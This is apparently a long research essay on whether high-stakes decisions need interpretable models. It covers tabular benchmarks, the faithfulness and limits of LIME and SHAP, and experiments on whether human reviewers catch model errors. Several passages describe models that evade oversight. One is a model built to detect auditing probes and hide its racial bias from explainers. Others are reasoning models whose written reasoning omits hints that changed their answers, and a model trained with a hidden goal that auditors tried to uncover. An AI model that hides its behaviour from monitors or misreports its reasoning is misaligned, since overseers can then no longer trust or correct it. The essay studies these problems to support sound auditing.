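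The additive model was only slightly behind LightGBM, which was among the leading methods until recently. In *TabArena*'s first results, from June 2025, LightGBM's average gap to the best method was 9.0 percent. That gap has since roughly doubled as new models have raised the best results. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks hadn't "made a dent" on many noisy problems and couldn't. That no longer looks right as a general claim about tabular data. Her own practical check also gives no reason to expect an equally accurate readable model when different types of model perform very differently.

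But the benchmark doesn't settle the matter for parole or credit, because its average covers many kinds of dataset, while Rudin's theory concerns those with very uncertain outcomes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their foundation model may do worse on such data, because they removed hard-to-predict examples from its training. They also report results from a second benchmark, BeyondArena, where some test cases come from later periods or new groups, as they would in real use. The best model on BeyondArena should beat a tuned combination of LightGBM models on 83 percent of datasets, compared with 96 percent on the first benchmark. None of the 41 methods in BeyondArena is an additive model with curves, so its results don't show how far behind a good readable model would be.

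Readable methods are improving too. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network built to be interpretable that beat other interpretable models on nearly all its test datasets. It matched boosted trees on some datasets and fell slightly short on another. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) discusses GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single step. A reader can check these curves even though nobody can follow how GAMformer chooses them.

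### Images and language

Rudin's argument from uncertainty doesn't apply to images, speech or text, which she calls "raw" data, because their outcomes are usually certain. A photograph, for example, either contains a chair or doesn't. Simple models also can't handle this kind of data. A points score can't identify a tumour from the brightness of individual pixels, and a short rule list can't summarise a patient's notes.

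She does think that image models can be partly readable. Her example is ProtoPNet, a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts of known species, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the similarity scores to reach its answer, and it was about as accurate as the opaque networks her colleagues built it from. A person can see which parts it compared and how much each one counted, but the similarities are calculated by another neural network, whose workings a person can't read. A radiologist using such a model on a medical scan could reject an absurd comparison, but might not know why two patches of tissue had received a high score.

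The type of data affects how Rudin's rule applies. Harris and colleagues built a network that predicts deaths after surgery using both a list of illnesses and a recording of the heart. A readable model might use the list just as well, but if nobody can build one that gets as much from the recording, the rule would let a hospital use the network.

### Who has to look, and how hard

Trying a few methods cannot prove that no readable model would be as accurate. The developer of an opaque model also has an incentive to search poorly. It could try one decision tree with an algorithm from 1984, get a bad result and claim that no alternative exists. Rudin and colleagues warn that such old algorithms rarely find the best trees. They recommend first measuring how well opaque models perform, then trying to match that with modern readable methods. On the FICO data, two of these methods took less than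 ten seconds each.

A thorough search for a readable model needs more than one method. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. For numerical predictions, additive models and short mathematical formulas usually did best. For yes-or-no predictions, which include most decisions about loans and bail, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of the data didn't show which would be. A regulator could therefore specify a set of methods that developers must try, and update the set every year or two.

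Rudin would require organisations that sell opaque models to search for readable ones, and would hold them accountable if an equally accurate one existed. Outsiders could help to enforce this with comparisons like hers between COMPAS and a set of three rules. But she had public records from Florida, and few outsiders can get a bank's repayment records or a hospital's patient files. She has also proposed a weaker requirement, that an organisation introducing an opaque model report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The organisation wouldn't have to prove that nothing better exists, but critics could see how hard it had tried to find a readable alternative.

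Rudin answers the complaint that readable models take more time and skill to build by arguing that, in high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. This argument is convincing for a national bail system but less so for a small clinic with no analyst, although the clinic could use a published score.

### What counts as equal accuracy

Suppose a lender decides a million applications a year. Its readable model gets 20 percent of them wrong, and an opaque one would get 19.5 percent wrong. That half-point difference means 5,000 more wrong decisions every year. If 1,000 of these are bad loans with an average loss of $8,000, they cost the lender $8 million. The other 4,000 are refusals of people who would have repaid.

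The lender might never notice the gap in accuracy, because in a test on 2,000 past applicants the readable model would make about 400 errors and the opaque one about 390, a difference chance could easily produce. A rule that treats models as equal whenever a test finds no clear difference would favour readable models most when the test is smallest. A better rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require enough test cases to detect it. It should also compare the models on the errors that matter most, since two models with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes about different people.

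The lender has to weigh the 5,000 errors against the defects that a reader might find. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the opaque model has a defect that tests would miss and a reader would catch, and that this defect would cause 50,000 wrong decisions a year. The expected harm is then also 5,000 wrong decisions a year, so the two models are equally harmful. At a chance of 2 percent the lender should prefer the opaque model, and at 20 percent the readable one. A lender with ten times as many applications would face the same choice, because both harms would be ten times as large. It would have more reason to search thoroughly for a better readable model, though, since it would pay for the search only once.

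Rudin answers worries about small accuracy gaps by arguing that a comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out what people learn by reading the model. In New York, correcting the data helped more than any change of algorithm. But a team can often use what it learns to improve an opaque model too, so this doesn't always justify deploying the readable one.

### A ban, a default or advice

Grady argues that requiring all high-risk systems to be interpretable would amount to banning opaque algorithms, including diagnostic tools that find biological relationships too complex for people to interpret. This is a good objection to a blanket requirement, but Rudin's rule is narrower and would allow such a tool if no readable model matched it. She adds that a readable model might find and use the same relationship. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether high-stakes decisions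 ever require an opaque model. If a regulator assumed that they never do, developers of useful tools might find it very hard to prove an exception. Rudin concedes that her rule could discourage companies from developing useful systems if regulators applied it too broadly.

It is easy to overestimate the losses from banning opaque models. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals. One had helped a bank in Asia use an opaque model to approve customers, and the bank's credit card base grew by 40 percent. But the model also used new kinds of data, such as how often people logged in to the bank's app. A readable model might have achieved much of the growth with the same data, and the interviewee reported no such comparison.

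Grady also worries that people will game a system they can read, as students might if they knew what an automatic essay grader rewarded. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement. This works for a borrower who pays off her debts, since she becomes a safer customer. It works less well for essays if the grader rewards long words, because a student can add those without writing any better.

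In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations that use social or demographic data to prioritise interpretable models and avoid "black box" systems. The ICO accepts that the most effective models for images, speech and video are likely to be opaque. Before choosing an opaque model, an organisation should consider the risks, make sure it has the skills and resources to manage the model, and have tools that can explain the results well enough for the setting. It should also record why it chose the model.

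This advice doesn't require an organisation to prove that no readable model would do as well. That makes it easier to follow than Rudin's rule, but also easier to satisfy with a weak justification. The ICO also describes how some banks and insurers make decisions about customers with a readable model and train an opaque "challenger" on the same data for comparison. This could supply better evidence, because they can measure how much accuracy they are giving up and reconsider if the gap grows.

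## Explanations produced after training, and whether they are true to the model

An organisation can follow the ICO's advice and still choose an opaque model if it has tools that explain the results well enough. These post-hoc explanations are claims about the model and can be false without a reviewer noticing, whereas someone who reads a points score is reading the model itself. This difference matters if the developer of an opaque model asks for the same regulatory relief as the maker of a points score, on the grounds that a reviewer can read the explanation instead.

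### How LIME and SHAP work

The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, change a model's inputs, record how the output responds and give each input a score. Neither requires access to the model's inner workings.

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Suppose a lender's model estimates that an applicant has a 30 percent chance of failing to repay. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of her application and runs the model on each one. It then looks for a simple weighted sum, g, that comes close to the model's estimates, especially for the copies most like the original. It picks the g with the lowest value of

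Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's estimate for it, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the real application. A cap on the number of inputs keeps g short. Researchers call g a local surrogate because it approximates the model only near this one applicant.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The model classified 94 percent of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The post-hoc explanation exposed a defect that the accuracy test had missed, as premise 4 of the safety argument requires.

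They also acknowledge that g can describe only steady effects, because it is a weighted sum. If the model's output changes sharply even among very similar applications, there may be no faithful g.

SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the output for this applicant and the average output. The score of input i is

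φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over every possible set of the other inputs, and v(S) is the output one would expect from the inputs in S alone. Suppose the lender's model has only two inputs, and the applicant has high card use and a short credit history.

| What is known about her | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 10% |
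| High card use only | 14% |
| Short history only | 12% |
| Both | 30% |

If card use comes first, it adds 4 percentage points and history then adds 16. If history comes first, it adds 2 points and card use then adds 18. The formula averages the two orders, so card use gets (4 + 18) / 2 = 11 points and history gets (16 + 2) / 2 = 9. These scores add up to the 20-point gap between this applicant and the average. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other set of additive scores meets three conditions they considered desirable, one of which is that the scores add up to this gap.

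Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP software usually fills it in with values from other people's records and averages the results. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software tries only a sample. Some of the filled-in records describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history.

### What an explanation has to get right

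The lender can't tell from the score of 11 how much the applicant's risk would fall if her card use became typical. According to the table, it would fall by 18 points, from 30 to 12. The score correctly measures card use's share of the gap, but using it to predict the effect of paying off her cards would give the wrong answer.

An exact definition of faithfulness therefore has to include what the explanation predicts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful to a particular model, for a given set of changes to the input, if the effects it predicts for those changes match the observed effects to within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, for example, an explanation would pass if it predicted that the applicant's risk would fall by 17 points, but fail if it predicted a fall of 11. The model must also have been trained on inputs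 with these kinds of changes, because its reaction to bizarre inputs may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that a list of important inputs is too vague to test until someone decides what it means. It might mean that the output depends on those inputs, or that those inputs alone are enough to produce it. Tests of these two claims can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

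Suppose a model starts at a risk score of 10, adds 50 if either of two credit agencies reports a bankruptcy, and adds 30 for missed payments. An applicant with missed payments and bankruptcy reports from both agencies scores 90. One explanation of her score names the first agency's report, and another names the missed payments. If an auditor deletes the first agency's report, the score stays at 90 because the other agency's report remains, while deleting the missed payments lowers it to 60, so the second explanation looks more faithful to the model. But if the auditor deletes everything except the named item, the first agency's report alone gives a score of 60 and the missed payments alone give 40, so the first explanation looks more faithful.

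The choice affects what people are told about their own cases. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using a version of SHAP to choose the reasons given for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant scored by a model in which higher scores count against her. Her short credit history and high card use together add 4 to her score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Fixing her card use alone would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either of the named reasons. If the card figure were a clerical error, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work either. If either of two faults is enough to trigger the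 same penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter.

Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe an imaginary tool that highlights random but meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the answers with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions even though every explanation was false. Asking doctors whether an explanation makes sense, or even measuring whether it helps them, therefore can't establish that it is faithful.

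Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be perfectly faithful, since any summary leaves something out. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and type of input. They would apply the same tests to models whose makers call them inherently interpretable, because some network designs thought to be interpretable turned out not to be. A points score passes these tests easily, since anyone can change an item and check that the total changes by the stated number of points.

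### Models that hid their bias

LIME and SHAP rely on altered records that often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how to exploit this difference to build models that discriminate against real people while their explanations look harmless.

Each model had three parts. A biased rule used only a sensitive trait, so that in the COMPAS data it predicted high risk for every African American defendant and low risk for everyone else. A harmless rule used an input unrelated to that trait, such as a made-up feature. A detector, trained to tell real records from altered ones, applied the biased rule to real defendants and the harmless rule to most of the altered records that the explanation methods used to test the model.

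| Data | Sensitive trait | Top place hidden from LIME | Top place hidden from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The last two columns give the share of test cases in which the sensitive trait no longer ranked as the most important input. The models built to fool LIME still made the same decision as the biased rule in every test case. Those built to fool SHAP sometimes misclassified real records as altered ones, and matched the biased rule's decision in 75 to 91 percent of cases.

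In this experiment, counting the COMPAS model's predictions by race would have revealed its bias to a regulator immediately, so this simple test was better than reading the explanations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an explanation offered as proof of fairness is "evidence only that the explanation was generated".

Defences have improved since then. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a method that detected the attack and recovered more faithful explanations on several datasets. The paper did not cover a developer who switches the deception on only occasionally. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats the experiment on credit and criminal justice models with a new explanation method, and certain attacks of this type did not mislead it. Slack and colleagues also found that models designed to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, so a regulator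 could make cheating harder by not announcing which method it will use.

These defences deal with known tricks. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) makes the broader objection that several explanations are usually defensible for the same decision, so a developer whose interests conflict with the reader's can choose the most flattering one without faking anything.

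### Different methods, different answers

A developer may have conflicting explanations to choose from. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards granting it in another.

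Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic. Among the 11 words each method ranked as most important, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But the correlation between two other methods, which scored individual pixels, was 0.001.

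Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because the methods measure different things, but the practitioners rarely treated it that way. When they were asked how they settled disagreements, 86 percent of their answers amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing.

A regulator can't rely on test results alone to choose a method, because the tests have weaknesses too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one common test checks whether the scores add up to the gap in the model's output. SHAP passes it automatically, as it did in the two-input example. Other tests delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure the change. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment on images in which the ranking of six methods depended on what replaced the deleted pixels.

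### What SHAP scores can't reveal

Even an honest developer using SHAP correctly may learn little about how the model would respond to a change. Suppose predicted risk rises by 0.2 percentage points for every extra percentage point of the credit limit used, and the average applicant uses 50 percent of her limit. Someone who uses 40 percent gets a score of 0.2 × (40 − 50) = −2 for card use because she is below average, even though using more of her limit would raise her predicted risk. Someone who uses exactly 50 percent gets a score of zero, even though the same increase in card use would raise her predicted risk just as much.

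A reader who knew the model was linear could correct for this. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that no correction works in general for more flexible models. Their theorem covers SHAP and any other method with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and when the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, each input's score must depend only on that input's effect.

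Choose any score for an input, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that input. If the type of model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, some model has both. The proof builds one by fixing its behaviour near the applicant and adjusting it further away until the average produces the chosen score. So a rising model and a falling model can receive identical scores. Someone who must decide between them from the scores alone faces the limit

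share of rising models recognised + share of falling models recognised ≤ 1

where each share is the worst case over all models of that kind. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee anything better.

This result covers every model a developer could have trained, and explanation methods may work better on the one in use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one input at a time to see whether raising it increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP answered these questions little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and some simpler methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

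Later results suggest that faithfulness varies widely from case to case. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured how closely explanations matched the behaviour of many equally good models. Rank correlations were between 0.63 and 0.71 for models of Californian house prices, but about 0.3 for models that rated wine from 11 correlated chemical measurements. Random scores would have given about zero. A regulator therefore could not safely approve SHAP for one model just because it had worked on another.

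### Correlated inputs and retraining

As the wine data illustrate, when two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs can at once match the model, stay the same when the developer retrains the model, and put every input in order. In their example, a credit model is trained 20 times with only the random starting point changed, and SHAP may rank income as the main factor about half the time and the ratio of debt to income the other half. They found this kind of instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

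Both rankings could be faithful, each to its own version of the model, so a faithfulness test done in January doesn't cover a model that the lender retrained in March. An auditor who uses SHAP to check whether a model relies on a proxy for race could also reach a different verdict after each retraining.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from at least 25 versions of the model, which cut reversals to below 1 percent, and reporting a tie when inputs are interchangeable. This suits a regulator who wants to know what the data generally support. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of those models decided her case. Related inputs can also be scored as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when inputs are correlated, scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions, while scores for groups can succeed. A lender may be able to support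 "too much existing debt" as a reason even when it can't say which measure of debt mattered most.

### Narrow questions with checkable answers

These failures mostly occur when a method tries to summarise a complicated model in a few numbers. Someone with a narrower question can often answer it by running the model repeatedly, however complex the model is. For example, to find out whether a credit model uses gender directly, an auditor can take 10,000 real applications, switch the gender on each and count how many decisions change.

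Bilodeau and colleagues show how reliable this approach can be. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an input ever changes the output by more than some amount, and tries values at random within a range. If at least a share q of those values would reveal the effect, the chance of finding it in n tries is at least

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each try has a 5 percent chance, q, of revealing the effect, 60 tries will find it about 95 percent of the time. The auditor never raises a false alarm, because she reports an effect only after seeing the output change. But q is hard to justify, because doing so requires some limit on how abruptly the output can change. The number of tries needed also grows very quickly if the effect appears only when several inputs change together. In one example, an auditor testing ten pixels for a watermark needs roughly 20,000 runs to find the effect more than 90 percent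 of the time.

This kind of test would probably have caught the biased COMPAS model too. A real defendant's record with only the race changed still looks much like a real record, so the detector would usually have applied the biased rule to it. But the test wouldn't catch a model that discriminates through postcodes, because changing the race in a record doesn't change the address.

Post-hoc methods can help auditors decide which narrow questions to ask. LIME highlighted the word "Posting", and anyone could then have confirmed the problem by deleting that word from the posts. An explanation used this way doesn't have to be right every time, because a separate test follows. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes a larger trial, in which Stanford researchers applied tools from seven companies to a range of lending models. FinRegLab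 concluded that such tools "hold promise" and that guidance from regulators could lead lenders to use them more consistently. That supports using the tools, a smaller step than letting them replace other evidence.

### When a language model explains itself

Evite and colleagues report that financial institutions are trying out large language models to turn SHAP scores into plain sentences for call-centre staff and compliance officers. These sentences can be wrong because they misstate the scores or because the scores misdescribe the credit model. A clerk can catch the first kind of error by comparing the text with the numbers, but catching the second requires the tests described above.

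A language model's account of its own answer is harder to check. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and it often looks careful. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether such reasoning mentioned what had changed the answer. They asked a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

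Both models are now out of date, and the figures for current ones may be quite different. The method is still useful. A hospital could add a patient's insurance status to a question about treatment and, if the advice changes, check whether the written reasoning mentions that status as a reason. For now, the results suggest that a reviewer learns something when a model writes that it followed the professor, but can't conclude that the professor's remark had no effect when the reasoning leaves it out.

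### Looking inside the network

Researchers who study internal mechanisms try to avoid this problem by examining the network's own calculations. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to an idea, such as a drug or deception, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes. If it does, they have evidence that the pattern has a causal effect on the output for the inputs they tested.

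The tools for finding important patterns need testing as much as LIME and SHAP do. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 internal features of a language model, then altered each feature to measure its real effect. In the simpler of two set-ups, the correlation between the scores and the size of the effects was 0.26. The scores had no detectable relationship with the direction of the effects, so a reader couldn't tell from them whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear model correlated better with direction, at 0.41.

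Examining a model after training can sometimes reveal a serious flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also searched the training data and probed the model's behaviour. The teams also knew there was something to find, which a regulator usually doesn't.

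Dario Amodei, whose company employs many interpretability researchers, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that governments should encourage interpretability research with light rules. He suggested that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought it was too early to mandate any particular test because nobody could yet say what a law should require. His proposal would add a duty to disclose without removing any other duty, so it isn't a case for regulatory relief.

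That same year, Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubted that the field would produce highly reliable ways to detect deception. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* he recommended interpretability as one safeguard among several, partly because researchers can't be sure that their tools have found everything that matters in a network. The two men disagree about how much the methods will eventually achieve, but neither position supports dropping other tests now.

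Some developers are trying to build language models that are easier to explain from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes training a model on the same kinds of altered input that its explanations will later rely on. An auditor would still have to test the explanations, but could delete part of an input without giving the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on. That would remove one of the main weaknesses of testing explanations after training.

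### What a regulator would have to verify

A regulator would need the developer to state a post-hoc explanation as a claim that could turn out to be false before giving any credit for it. "If this applicant's card use had been typical, her estimated risk would have been 18 points lower" is specific enough, while "These were the main factors" is too vague. The developer would also have to state the tolerance for error and name the explanation method before seeing which one gives the most convenient answers.

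An auditor independent of the developer should then choose real cases at random, make the stated changes and compare the results with the predictions. If 300 explanations all pass, the regulator can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 would fail. That confidence applies only to the kinds of cases in the sample, so groups that matter, such as older patients or applicants with short credit histories, need their own samples. The altered records must be realistic, and the auditor must test the version of the model in use and repeat the test after retraining.

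The developer of an opaque model therefore has more to prove than the developer of a points score. The developer can also expect less regulatory relief, because an auditor who can run the model thousands of times to check its explanations can also test it directly for bias or unstable outputs. A regulator could reasonably accept 300 accurate explanations as proof that a lender gives its applicants honest reasons, but not as a substitute for repayment records.

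## Whether people catch errors in models they can inspect

Premise 3 of the safety argument is that a competent reviewer who sees the basis of a model's outputs will find the defects that matter. If reviewers overlook those defects, neither an accurate explanation nor a points score that anyone can read makes people safer. Researchers can test the premise by giving people a model with a known fault and recording whether they correct for it.

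Reviewers do different jobs. A doctor who doubts one patient's risk score is checking for a single wrong output. An auditor who asks whether the score misjudges everyone with asthma is looking for a systematic flaw. A loan officer who uses a tool every day has to decide when to rely on it, which includes not overriding it when it is right. The auditor may have weeks, while the doctor and the loan officer usually have minutes.

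### One bedroom and three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which about 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Both groups had the same facts and predictions, so any difference in their estimates came from whether they saw the weights.

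Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which was far too much. This flaw was visible to anyone who could see the model's weights.

In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of a two-input version were best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

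The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment, and their later experiments fit this explanation. When participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, seeing the weights no longer did harm. In the last experiment it did harm again, except when a message in red warned people that the combination of rooms was unusual. With the warning, people corrected the price more, and there was no clear difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't.

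These participants earned between $1 and $2.50 and had no special knowledge of property, so a professional valuer might have done better. The researchers did do better. They saw from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they designed the strange apartment to exploit this. Inspecting the weights therefore helped people who were looking for a systematic flaw, even though it didn't help participants who were pricing one apartment after another.

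### Clinicians and a biased model

In a trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge what had caused acute respiratory failure in patients described to them. Without AI, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. About half also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

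| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the damage from the biased model by about 2 points, but this could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 3 points of extra harm to 7 points of benefit. Even with a 7-point benefit, clinicians would have done better without the biased model. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

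Professionals can also miss errors they have the skill to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

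These readers could see the whole mammogram and usually rated such images correctly. Their problem was automation bias, so giving them more to read might not have solved it. *MDEF-AI* (2026) lists time pressure, a highly accurate system and an attention-grabbing display among the main causes of this bias.

### The average effect of an explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles. Among 7,706 participants who had an AI's help, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone with explanations would outperform someone without them about 52.5 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it was small enough to be due to chance.

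AI with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found the same pattern among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's prediction, and only to 88.5 percent when they also saw an explanation.

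These averages are limited evidence about premise 3 because they combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, which could hide an improvement in catching errors. Also, most of the studies Haag pooled used post-hoc explanations, and people might do better with a points score.

Feedback may matter more than the type of explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 74 studies found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, whether or not they saw explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed those studies. When people saw explanations but were not told the right answers afterwards, the combination performed 0.31 standard deviations below the better partner alone. When they got both explanations and this feedback, it performed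 0.30 above, although the plausible range included zero. Only ten of the studies gave any feedback and none tested its effect directly, so other differences between the studies might account for the result.

People who find out whether a model's predictions were correct can work out which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But a loan officer may wait two years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and she never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. A developer could partly make up for this lack of feedback by training officers on old cases with known outcomes.

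### Explanations that are cheap to check

The most encouraging laboratory results come from experiments with mazes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

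In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit, but in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it made them do so less often. Following a coloured line and looking for a wall takes much less effort than solving such a maze alone. The benefit was smaller when the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which people had to trace for themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

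Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. In a simplified version of this idea, a reviewer checks an output if

e × d × L > c

where e is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is what an uncorrected error would cost her, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a tool is wrong 20 percent of the time, checking catches half of its errors, and each uncorrected error costs her an hour of extra work. Checking is then worth up to 6 minutes of her time. If the tool improves until it is wrong only 2 percent of the time, checking is worth 36 seconds.

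This would explain why even unbiased people check accurate systems less. It also shows a problem with relying on professionals to protect others, because L may be small for the person who does the checking. An applicant could lose her home through an error that barely affects the loan officer.

The mazes were also easy to check because a highlighted route that crosses no wall proves that the exit is right. Even an accurate list of the factors behind a credit score can't show whether the applicant will repay. The FDA's example of a kidney tool that follows practice guidelines is more like the maze.

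A diagnosis with step-by-step reasons falls somewhere in between. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists received 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Advice from GPT-4 | Gain over working alone (percentage points) | Followed a wrong diagnosis with wrong reasons |
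|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. But radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation, so catching more errors can't explain much of their advantage. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80 percent of cases instead of 75. The radiologists' advantage remained significant after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

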